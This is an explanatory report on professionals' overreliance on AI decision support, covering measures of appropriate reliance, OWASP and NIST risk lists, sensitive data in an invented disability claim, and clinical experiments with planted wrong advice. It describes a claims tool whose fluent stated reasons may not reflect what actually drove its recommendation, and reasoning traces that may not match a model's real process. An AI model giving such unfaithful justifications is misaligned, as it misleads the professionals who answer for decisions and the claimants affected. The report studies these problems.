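# Overreliance, hidden reasoning and sensitive data in AI decision support for professionals

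## AI advice and the professional who answers for it

AI decision support is software that gives a recommendation or an analysis to a person, who then makes the decision and answers for it. A hospital doctor sees a ranked list of likely diagnoses beside the patient's chart. A lawyer gets a memo on whether a case is worth bringing. An insurance assessor opens a claim file that has a recommendation to reject at the top.

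The idea is much older than today's AI. A system for diagnosing abdominal pain went into operation at a Leeds university hospital in 1971. Reportedly, 91.8% of its diagnoses were correct, compared with 79.6% of the clinicians'. Designers of early clinical systems tended to assume doctors would enter the findings, wait for the answer and act on it. Designers now expect doctors to combine the system's knowledge with their own, keep the useful suggestions and reject the wrong ones.

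In automated decision-making, by contrast, the output takes effect without human involvement, as when a lender's software rejects an application and emails the applicant. The law treats such decisions separately. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. In 2025, the United Kingdom replaced its version of this general prohibition with conditions that include meaningful human review and a right to contest the decision.

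Human and automated decisions are easy to tell apart in principle but harder in practice. An assessor who clicks "confirm" on two hundred recommendations a day is formally the decision-maker, but may not be making the decisions. After engaging with more than 30 employers, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office concluded in March 2026 that most organisations did not recognise that they were making solely automated decisions. One therefore has to ask both whether a human took part and whether that human would have decided differently if the recommendation had been bad.

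### What sets a professional apart

A professional who takes bad advice from a chatbot is usually deciding about somebody else, under obligations that most software users don't have. The first is a duty of care. A doctor or lawyer must bring to the case the skill and diligence of a competent member of the profession, and having followed the software is not obviously a defence. The second is a duty of confidentiality. Patients and clients disclose facts they would tell few other people because they can't get treatment, advice or money otherwise, and the professional may use those facts for that purpose but must not otherwise disclose them. Finally, the professional is personally accountable. A regulator can take away a doctor's licence and a judge can sanction a lawyer, but neither can penalise a program in a comparable way.

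People and companies have already had to answer in court for AI errors. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, an entry in a list of software risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), cites fictitious legal cases that ChatGPT produced and that caused serious trouble in court. It also cites an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed travellers, after which the airline lost a lawsuit.

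These duties vary considerably by country and profession. An insurance assessor's duties are less demanding than a surgeon's, and the assessor works for the company that would have to pay the claim. The duties can also conflict. An assessor's duty of care is a reason to give the tool the whole file, since more information may produce better advice, but confidentiality is a reason to withhold some of it.

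### Language models and reasoning models

Most of the newer tools run on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each word or word-fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing, and then adjusting them further towards the kind of answer that people rate highly. The generative AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide from the US government's standards institute, explains that this kind of prediction can produce confident but false text as well as accurate text. NIST calls the false text "confabulation" and considers it a natural result of the way the models work. This is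 awkward for professionals because the same process produces true and false paragraphs in the same tone.

A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers, largely by rewarding it for correct solutions to problems whose answers can be checked. These written steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Each line of the trace becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can split a problem into parts, try one approach, drop it and try another, though this takes more computing time. The user often sees a shortened version of the trace, or none of it. The reasons in the final answer are separate text written for the reader and may not match the trace. The trace itself may not match the process that actually produced the answer.

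### An invented claim

The following case and the tool in it are invented. An insurance assessor has to decide a claim for disability income, a monthly payment to someone who cannot work because of illness. Three of the record's ten fields are sensitive, meaning that disclosing or using them can harm the person they describe.

| Field | Entry | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 46 | |
| Occupation | Warehouse shift supervisor | |
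| Monthly earnings before the claim | 3,400 | |
| Policy start date | March 2021 | |
| Waiting period before payment | 13 weeks | |
| Last day worked | 9 January 2026 | |
| Earlier claims | None | |
| Diagnosis | Recurrent depression | Yes |
| Medication | An antidepressant, daily | Yes |
| Union membership | Member | Yes |

The tool recommends rejecting the claim and gives its reasons in a fluent paragraph. According to the paragraph, the claimant has completed the waiting period but has not shown incapacity, because the reported condition does not rule out desk-based work. The paragraph does not mention the medication or the union.

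The recommendation is wrong. This policy pays if illness prevents the claimant from doing her own job, and in this example she clearly meets that test. Whether she could work at a desk matters only under a different kind of policy. The assessor could check this in the policy wording, which is two clicks away.

Nobody has told the assessor that the insurer rents the tool from a vendor, that the tool sends all ten fields to a reasoning model hosted by a third company, or that the model writes a reasoning trace the tool does not display.

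Three connected things can now go wrong. The assessor may accept the rejection, which would be overreliance, meaning roughly that they accept a wrong output or hand over a judgement that was theirs to make. The assessor also cannot see how the recommendation arose. The model may have confused two kinds of policy, or the diagnosis or union membership may have tipped the result and the explanation about desk work been added afterwards. The assessor cannot tell which happened from the paragraph alone, although the first is a mistake about insurance and the second may be unlawful discrimination. Finally, the assessor does not know which fields shaped the result or where they were sent, so cannot tell the claimant.

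The three sensitive fields don't all raise the same worry. The diagnosis has a legitimate use here, because nobody can decide a disability claim without some account of the illness. The medication mostly repeats the diagnosis for anyone who knows what the drug treats, so deleting only the diagnosis would protect the claimant very little. The union membership has no bearing on the claim and is in the record because a union representative helped the claimant with the form.

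A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. If the vendor displayed the full reasoning trace, the assessor might spot the confusion over the policy or a stray remark about the union. But the trace may well repeat the diagnosis, and every screen and log that included the trace would then contain another copy of the diagnosis.

### Responsible AI and the published lists

Responsible AI, when it is more than a slogan, is an organisation's routine work of deciding what an AI system may do and who answers for it, testing the system before and after release, and repairing or withdrawing it when the tests go badly. NIST sorts this work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. At the insurer, governing would mean naming the person who owns the claims tool and has the authority to switch it off. Mapping would mean writing down which claims and fields the tool handles and whom its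 errors would hurt. Measuring could mean running the tool on old claims whose right outcome the insurer knows. Managing would mean acting on the results, even when they are unwelcome.

NIST's profile for generative AI, published in July 2024 as AI 600-1, adds a list of twelve risks, but it is an uneven guide to the assessor's situation. Its working group concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure, and the suggested actions mostly follow those four subjects. They don't include how a tired professional responds to a plausible recommendation, although the list of risks covers it.

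OWASP, a security organization, writes its lists for developers and security teams. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its top ten risks for language-model applications in August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new edition, explains the ranking method. A vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking, and the rest is based on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

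Sensitive data is the concern that both lists name most directly. OWASP ranks "sensitive information disclosure" second, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines this as a system exposing confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel. That definition would cover the claimant's diagnosis appearing in another customer's chat, but not obviously her union membership influencing the recommendation in a tool the insurer had approved, because the data never leaves an authorised channel. NIST's "data privacy" risk is broader because it includes unauthorised use as well as leakage. NIST also warns that a model may combine information from different places to correctly infer sensitive facts that nobody disclosed, and that predictions from personal data or protected attributes can contribute to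 adverse decisions. Its separate risk of "value chain and component integration" fits the insurer's arrangement with the vendor and the hosting company quite well, since it concerns third-party components that reduce transparency or accountability for the downstream user.

Hidden reasoning has no entry in either list. The closest thing in NIST's profile is a passage under confabulation on outputs containing "confabulated logic or citations", which purport to justify the answer and may lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. The tool's paragraph about desk work could be a case of this. The assessor wants to see reasoning that stays hidden, and OWASP's entry on "hidden context exposure" mostly covers a different problem. As Invicti describes it, the danger is that an attacker extracts the operator's instructions, tool descriptions and retrieved documents that sit in the model's input out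 of the user's sight.

OWASP has reclassified the remaining risk, overreliance. In 2023 it had its own entry, ranked ninth, about systems or people "overly depending on LLMs without oversight". The 2025 edition reduced it to a "related issue" within the entry on misinformation. Misinformation has since risen from ninth place to seventh, and according to Infosecurity Magazine the 2026 entry covers false or unsupported output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an AI agent's action, so the assessor is now one case among several. Invicti considers the older emphasis on over-trusting users too narrow, because a model's output can now trigger actions in other software without anyone reading it first. That seems right for agents, but decision support is meant to inform a person's judgment, and the broader label makes that person's role harder to see.

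Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioners' vote but near the top in the incident data, which Invicti calls the widest gap in the list. This suggests that misinformation is more serious than practitioners had assumed, but it does not show how common overreliance is. Vulnerability databases collect faults in software, so they will probably never include a case where an assessor wrongly rejects one claim on a tool's advice.

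NIST covers the human side under "human-AI configuration", meaning arrangements and interactions between a person and an AI system that can go wrong in several ways, including over-reliance and its opposite, unnecessary aversion. Aversion deprives experts and the people they serve of useful help. A doctor who ignored the Leeds system on principle, for example, would have turned down advice that was, on the reported figures, better than the clinicians' own. NIST also treats over-reliance as an example of automation bias, or excessive deference to automated systems, which conflates a behaviour with a tendency that may lead to it. OWASP's 2025 wording is similarly loose. It describes overreliance as excessive trust together with a failure to verify, so an assessor who confirmed a rejection without reading it would seem to be overrelying on the system even if the rejection was correct.

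## What counts as overreliance

Whether the assessor overrelied by confirming a correct rejection without reading it depends on the definition. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition, which covers both adopting a wrong output and delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. The assessor did not adopt a wrong output, but they did overrely by delegating, because it was their job to judge whether the claimant could work and they left that judgement to the tool.

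"Undesirable" is vague, and the definition doesn't say by whose standard. For professionals, their duties largely determine the standard. If the law, the employer or the insurance policy assigns a judgement to a person, that person overrelies by handing it to a tool, whatever the tool recommends. Much delegation is harmless. For example, an assessor can let the tool count the thirteen weeks of the waiting period, because that is only arithmetic.

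Even researchers who adopt this definition find it hard to apply consistently. When Ibrahim and colleagues counted overreliance among 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, they used three language models to look for cases where people relied on a system "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". An assessor who read every page and was still fooled would meet the definition but would not be counted. The difference between the definition and the count is probably small in a database of incidents, because something had already gone wrong in every case. It could be large in an ordinary claims department, where most recommendations are right.

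### Misuse and disuse

The idea of overreliance comes from research on automated machinery. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, classified the errors people make with automation, and later researchers still use two of their terms, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which they linked to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the opposite error, which Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe as under-use. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined their potential benefits.

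A ship's crew watches a machine that is already acting, but nothing happens to a claim until the assessor decides it. Overreliance on decision support is therefore usually a decision rather than a failure to step in. This makes it easier to count, since each case has a recommendation, a decision and, at least in principle, a right answer. Underreliance, the counterpart of disuse, means rejecting or ignoring a correct output. One person can easily overrely and underrely in the same morning, so sorting professionals into those who trust machines too much and those who trust them too little is a little misleading.

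### Trust, bias, complacency and dependence

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, stress that reliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling or an attitude, so an observer can see it directly. Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See define roughly as the expectation that someone or something will help you reach your goals when the situation is uncertain and you are vulnerable. Schemmer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject one particular suggestion. People also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, which doesn't require much trust.

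People's ratings of their own reliance only partly match their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of how far they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. An insurer that surveys its assessors about their reliance on the claims tool will learn something, but not much, about what they do with it. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) asked 134 industrial decision-makers how willing they would be to rely on a system for later decisions. They called this "intended reliance" and treated it as a precursor to actual reliance.

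Automation bias and complacency are different causes of overreliance. In the disability claim example, one assessor reads the doctor's letter, sees that the claimant can't do her job, and still confirms the rejection because they assume the tool is right. This is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. Another assessor never opens the letter because the tool has been right all month. This is complacency, a failure to check. Both accept a wrong rejection, but requiring assessors to open every letter would help only the complacent one. A third assessor might read everything, weigh it fairly and still accept the rejection because they, like the tool, confuse the two kinds of policy. This is overreliance without automation bias or complacency, and the remedy is to teach the assessor how the policies differ.

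Ibrahim and colleagues use "overdependence" for a long-term pattern in which a person uses the system in place of their own judgement and learning. Loss of skill is one likely result. Overdependence can reinforce overreliance, but either can occur alone. For example, an assessor who can no longer interpret a policy without the tool is dependent on it even if every recommendation they have accepted was right.

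### Two measures and a hundred claims

If an assessor and a tool both say "pay", the assessor's decision to pay reveals nothing about reliance. Schemmer and colleagues designed their measures around this problem. They borrowed a procedure from research on human advisers, in which a person makes a first judgement, sees the advice and then decides again. The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first judgement and the advice coincide. From the rest they build two ratios:

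- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases with a wrong first judgement and correct advice in which the person switches to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with a correct first judgement and wrong advice in which the person holds firm.

A person who scored 100% on both measures would have told good advice from bad every time. Failing to switch to correct advice counts as underreliance, and giving up a correct judgement for wrong advice counts as overreliance.

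In an invented example, an assessor decides whether to pay or reject each of 100 insurance claims, and notes a first judgement on each before seeing the tool's recommendation. The tool is right on 80 claims and wrong on 20.

| First judgement | Tool's advice | Claims | Finally right | Finally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 5 | 7 |
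| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | | 100 | 79 | 21 |

Relative AI reliance is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Relative self-reliance is 5 out of 12, or about 42%. Working alone, the assessor would have decided 50 + 12 = 62 claims correctly. With the tool's advice, they decided 50 + 24 + 5 = 79 correctly, which is 17 more than they would have alone but one fewer than if they had always accepted the tool's judgement. An assessor who always knew which of the two judgements to prefer would have decided 50 + 30 + 12 = 92 correctly. Even that assessor would have got the last eight claims wrong, because the assessor and the tool made the same mistake on them.

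So the assessor got 13 decisions wrong that they could have got right. In seven they overrelied, giving up a right answer, and in six they underrelied, keeping a wrong one. A self-reliance of 42% looks far worse than an AI reliance of 80%, but the counts are close because the tool was right much more often than it was wrong, which gave the assessor 30 opportunities to underrely and only 12 to overrely in this sense.

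Schemmer and colleagues also use "appropriate reliance" in an all-or-nothing sense, in which a person relies appropriately only if the person and the AI together perform better than either would alone. The assessor doesn't meet this standard, having made 79 correct decisions with the tool when the tool alone made 80. Two more correct decisions would have changed that result, so the standard seems too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and the two ratios are more informative.

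The assessor also accepted a wrong output in the eight claims that they and the tool both got wrong, so by the common definition they overrelied 15 times, not seven. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases partly for an ethical reason, because it matters whether the AI led someone to abandon a correct decision or the person would have been wrong anyway. That is fair if the aim is to measure the tool's influence, but agreement may also influence people. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion reduced people's scrutiny of its reasoning. An assessor who felt unsure about one of those eight claims might have looked up the policy wording if the tool had not seemed to settle the matter. Neither ratio would capture this effect, because no decision changed.

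How to interpret the ratios also depends on whether correct first judgements reflect skill or guessing. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and the researchers chose reviews so that the advice was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw the advice without an explanation switched to correct advice only 30% of the time and kept a correct judgement despite wrong advice 72% of the time. They were right on just 55.5% of reviews unaided and 53.9% with advice, when guessing would have given 50%. Many of the correct judgements they kept were therefore probably guesses, so the 72% is weak evidence that they could tell good advice from bad.

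### Hard cases

People commonly define overreliance as accepting a wrong output. Other cases fit this definition less clearly than the disability claim, where the output was wrong, the assessor could have found the error in two clicks, and the claimant lost money.

A doctor asks a tool for a drug dose adjusted to a patient's kidney function. The hospital has checked the tool on thousands of doses, and the dose it gives is within the normal range, but a calculation error has made it wrong for this patient. The doctor prescribes it. By the definition, the doctor has overrelied, though it is hard to say what a sensible doctor should have done differently, short of calculating every dose without the tool. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes the terms outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI was right in the particular case, and strategy-graded reliance,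 which depends on whether following it was a sensible strategy beforehand. The doctor's reliance was sensible as a strategy even though the outcome was bad. A hospital that wants to count the patients the tool misdirects should judge by outcome. Strategy is the better standard for a disciplinary panel, because "overreliance" sounds like an accusation, which would be unfair to this doctor.

Luck can also work in the professional's favour. Suppose the tool recommends rejecting a claim that the insurer ought to pay on all the evidence in the file, and the assessor follows the recommendation. A month later, the doctor's letter turns out to be forged. Rejection was the right result, so an insurer that scores decisions by outcome will credit the assessor with following good advice. This seems wrong, and it is better to judge an output by the evidence available and the rules in force when the tool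 gave it. By that standard, the advice was bad and the assessor overrelied on it, although no honest claimant suffered.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that for open-ended tasks, "overreliance" could mean relying on a language model and not achieving the desired outcome, because such tasks often lack a correct output to compare with. But under this definition, a lawyer who took sound advice would have overrelied if they lost in front of an unsympathetic judge. The definition would also exclude a lawyer who took terrible advice and won.

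Some outputs are partly right and partly wrong. Suppose a lawyer accepts a five-page memo that correctly concludes that a case is worth bringing and cites sound authorities, but gives the wrong filing deadline. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that users may rely on a single sentence, an argument or the general direction of a text while rejecting the rest, whereas older measures are based on a single recommendation that the user accepts or rejects. They suggest comparing the user's draft with the final version to see how much of the model's text remains. That would show how heavily the lawyer used the memo, but the wrong deadline is only a few characters long and would hardly affect the score. It makes more sense to apply the definition to each statement on which the decision or the next step depends, in which case the lawyer relied appropriately on the conclusion but overrelied on the deadline.

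Some questions have no agreed answer. For example, a client has to choose between a settlement now and a possibly larger sum in two years, and the choice depends on how much she minds the wait and the risk. The tool recommends settling. Parts of its advice, such as its estimate of the legal costs, can be plainly wrong, and the definition covers those in the usual way. But the recommendation itself can't be wrong in the way a filing date can. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* is about personal and moral advice of this sort, and it cites evidence that AI advice can sway moral judgements even when the advice is inconsistent. The part of the definition about delegation applies here. A lawyer who passes on the recommendation without asking the client what she wants has handed over a judgement that belonged to the client, and that would be overreliance even if she were happy with the settlement.

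The definition is most awkward when the tool is better than the person using it. Schemmer and colleagues discuss an example from earlier automation research in which the machine is right 99% of the time and the human 50%. The sensible policy is always to follow the machine, but that means accepting a wrong output once in every hundred cases, and each one counts as overreliance under the definition. The assessor with the 100 claims faces a milder version of this problem. If they had accepted every output, they would have scored 80 instead of 79, but with a relative self-reliance of zero.

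Whether a person should always follow a tool depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no detectable pattern, from systematic ones, which people may learn to spot. If all the errors are random, the person should always follow the tool if it does better than they do on average, and never if it does worse. If the errors are systematic, it is better to judge case by case. The claims tool's confusion between two kinds of policy is systematic, and an assessor who knew about it could catch it every time. Accepting every recommendation would leave 12 of the 100 claims wrong that the assessor could have corrected. A professional who always accepts the recommendation, even where that would be the most accurate policy, contributes nothing to the decision, and it's hard to see how they could honestly answer for it.

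### How often people rely, and how well they choose

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, see a deeper confusion in the usual definition. When a person with AI advice does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, this suggests that the person should have followed the AI more. But the individual decisions in such experiments often show that the biggest losses came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests following it less. The 100 claims show the same conflict. The assessor looks too sceptical because their 79 lies between 62 for the assessor alone and 80 for the AI alone, but also too credulous because seven of the 13 lost decisions came from overreliance.

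Guo and colleagues resolve the conflict by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person goes with the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own:

reliance level = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ first judgement)

They then imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the same case, first judgement and recommendation, and picks whichever judgement has the better expected result. This decision-maker's reliance level is the appropriate one. A real person overrelies if their level is higher and underrelies if it is lower.

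The assessor and the tool disagreed on 30 + 12 = 42 claims, and the assessor followed the tool on 24 + 7 = 31 of them, a reliance level of 74%. An ideal decision-maker who could always tell when the tool was right would follow it on 30 of the 42, or 71%. The assessor therefore overrelies by only one claim.

Following the tool once too often lowers the score only slightly. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it 31 times would take all 30 pieces of correct advice and one piece of wrong advice, and would score 91 instead of 92. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall reliance loss. The remaining gap, from 91 to the assessor's 79, is discrimination loss, which comes from following the tool on the wrong claims. They express both losses as fractions of what careful combination could add to the score of the better of the two judges working alone, which here is 92 − 80 = 12 claims. Reliance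 loss is then 1/12, about 8%, and discrimination loss is 12/12, so the assessor's poor choices lose as many claims as careful combination could have added.

Counted case by case, seven of the 13 lost decisions come from overreliance and six from underreliance. Guo and colleagues instead attribute one to excess reliance and 12 to relying on the tool for the wrong claims. The two counts are consistent. Six of the claims on which the assessor wrongly followed the tool can be paired with the six on which they wrongly resisted it. Swapping the assessor's choices within each pair would correct all 12 decisions and leave the reliance level unchanged. The seventh wrongly followed recommendation has no partner, so it counts as excess reliance.

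This assessor followed the tool in 31 disagreements, of which 24 ended correctly and seven were cases of overreliance. If a manager responded by telling assessors to trust the tool less, an assessor who became more sceptical across the board would undo about three good decisions for every bad one. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with AI advice. Participants followed the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, as the original researchers suspected, but most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, and very little came from this excess.

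One weakness of the framework is that the benchmark of 92 assumes the file always contains enough to show who is right. Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker knows only what the available information can support. They estimate an upper bound for the benchmark by treating the experimental results as if they held no randomness, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases together. How much the files reveal can change the verdict on an assessor. If nothing in them helped to tell good recommendations from bad, the ideal decision-maker would follow the tool on all 42 disagreements, since the tool was right on 30 of them, and an assessor who followed it on 31 would be underrelying.

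Under Guo and colleagues' definition, someone can also accept a lot of bad advice without overrelying. Suppose an assessor follows the tool on exactly 30 of the 42 disagreements, but these include all 12 on which it was wrong and only 18 of the 30 on which it was right. Their reliance level is perfect, so by this definition they neither overrely nor underrely, yet their score falls to 68. A claimant whose valid claim was among those 12 would find this odd. The case-by-case sense of overreliance suits a claimant, court or regulator asking whether a particular decision went wrong because somebody accepted bad advice. Guo and colleagues' analysis is better suited to a manager or designer deciding whether people need to follow the tool less or need help to see when it is wrong.

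### What acceptance rates leave out

An organisation's software can easily log the acceptance rate, which is how often people accept the tool's recommendations. For the 100 claims, the rate is 89%, made up of 58 claims on which the assessor already agreed with the tool and 31 on which they changed their mind to agree with it.

The acceptance rate is a poor measure of the quality of the work. With the same first judgements and the same tool, an assessor who followed the tool in 31 of the 42 disagreements would have an acceptance rate of 89%, but could have decided anywhere from 69 to 91 claims correctly, depending on which 31 they chose. The rate also doesn't distinguish an assessor who studied every file from one who clicked "confirm" on nearly all of them.

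There is no agreed threshold for overreliance. Figliè and colleagues list three tests that researchers have used, and the assessor in the example fails only the first. Under that test, reliance may be excessive if people accept recommendations more often than the system is accurate. The assessor ends up agreeing with 89% of recommendations, and the system is 80% accurate. Under the second, reliance may be excessive if people accept wrong recommendations more often than right ones. The assessor ends up agreeing with 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations (75%) and 74 of the 80 right ones (about 93%). Under the third, reliance may be excessive if people give up right answers for wrong advice more readily than wrong answers for right advice. The assessor gives up 58% of right answers when the advice is wrong and 80% of wrong answers when the advice is right.

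Published rates of overreliance need the same care, because they use different denominators. The assessor's hundred decisions can produce three different rates. The assessor accepted 15 of the 20 wrong outputs, which is 75%. On 12 claims the assessor's own judgement was correct and the tool was wrong, and the assessor gave up that judgement on seven of them, which is 58%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives a formula that divides those seven by all 42 disagreements, which is 17%.

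Researchers have not yet settled on a definition of overreliance. Of the 22 experiments in the review, ten count every accepted wrong output as overreliance, whatever the person thought at first. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and the remaining two assess whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful. In this last scheme, switching from a wrong judgement to correct advice is called "beneficial over-reliance", which would be a contradiction in terms under the common definition. Eight experiments report how often people agreed with the AI, and eight report how often they switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither figure shows whether the reliance was appropriate.

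Combined scores can mislead too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which a measure of appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points when the advice came with explanations. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%), and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. When most of the advice is right, a score that adds correct acceptances to correct rejections will generally rise if people just follow the advice more often.

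An insurer that wanted a better measure of overreliance than the acceptance rate would have to record what assessors thought before they saw the recommendation. The tool currently puts the recommendation at the top of the file, so there is no first judgement to record, and asking for one would change how assessors work. The insurer would also have to find out which decisions were right. Appeals will reveal some wrongful rejections, but people paid by mistake have little reason to complain, so the errors the insurer finds will be a skewed sample of the errors it makes. Experimenters avoid both problems by choosing tasks with known answers and, in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, by having participants decide before they see the advice. Twenty of the studies also recruited lay people or crowd workers, so researchers have rarely tested these measures on people who know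 the work and are accountable for the result.

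## How often professionals follow wrong advice, and why

Most of the experiments on working professionals come from medicine, and their results are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which covers 45 of the 5,850 articles screened, reports that AI tools sometimes improve clinicians' decisions and sometimes don't, and that the reason isn't always clear. To study overreliance, researchers usually deliberately include wrong advice and see who follows it.

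### Planted errors

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on the BI-RADS scale, the standard measure of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating said to be from a new AI product, but the product didn't exist and the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

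| Readers | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with only 20 residents in breast imaging, also found much less automation bias among those with more training.

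These drops overstate the harm that wrong advice does because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the gap is the lost benefit of right ones. Comparing wrong advice with unaided decisions measures the harm more directly. In a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level. So the harm is real, but its size in the mammogram experiment is uncertain.

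The mammogram readers also knew that no patient depended on their answers, and they saw wrong suggestions in 30% of the test cases, far more often than they would with a system in clinical use. It isn't clear which way these conditions bias the result. Readers who often see errors have more reason to become suspicious than a hospital radiologist whose software is nearly always right.

*Black Box Warning* describes an older study of real patients in which computer readings of electrocardiograms had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted a quarter of these wrong diagnoses, and 10% of all the wrong diagnoses led to unnecessary drugs. The acceptance rate was well below the rates in the mammogram experiment, but the task was different.

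A tool can also mislead professionals by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors, so these figures don't carry over to a screening clinic. But a professional who takes the lack of a prompt to mean that nothing is wrong can accept a wrong output without ever seeing a recommendation.

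Language models give longer advice, with more supporting argument, than tools that output only a category or a flag. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol for a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The errors were subtle, but a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

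Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports mean scores of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

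The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than these averages suggest. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Nobody had told them to use it, which makes the result more worrying than if they had been following instructions.

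A course of this length did not fully protect the physicians from flawed advice, but it may have helped. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so untrained physicians might have done even worse. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

### Good advice that went unused

Goh and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite problem, with physicians who could use GPT-4 scoring well below the model alone. They gave complex written cases to 50 physicians, all of whom had conventional resources and half of whom also had GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez reports median scores of 74% for physicians without the model and 76% for those with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups ran from minus 4 to plus 8 points, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

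If the physicians had followed GPT-4 uncritically, their scores should have been much closer to 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that some physicians prompted the model badly, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations. Underreliance would fit with algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject found this aversion, and that it was strongest among highly trained experts. The result with GPT-4 may also depend on the task. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks.

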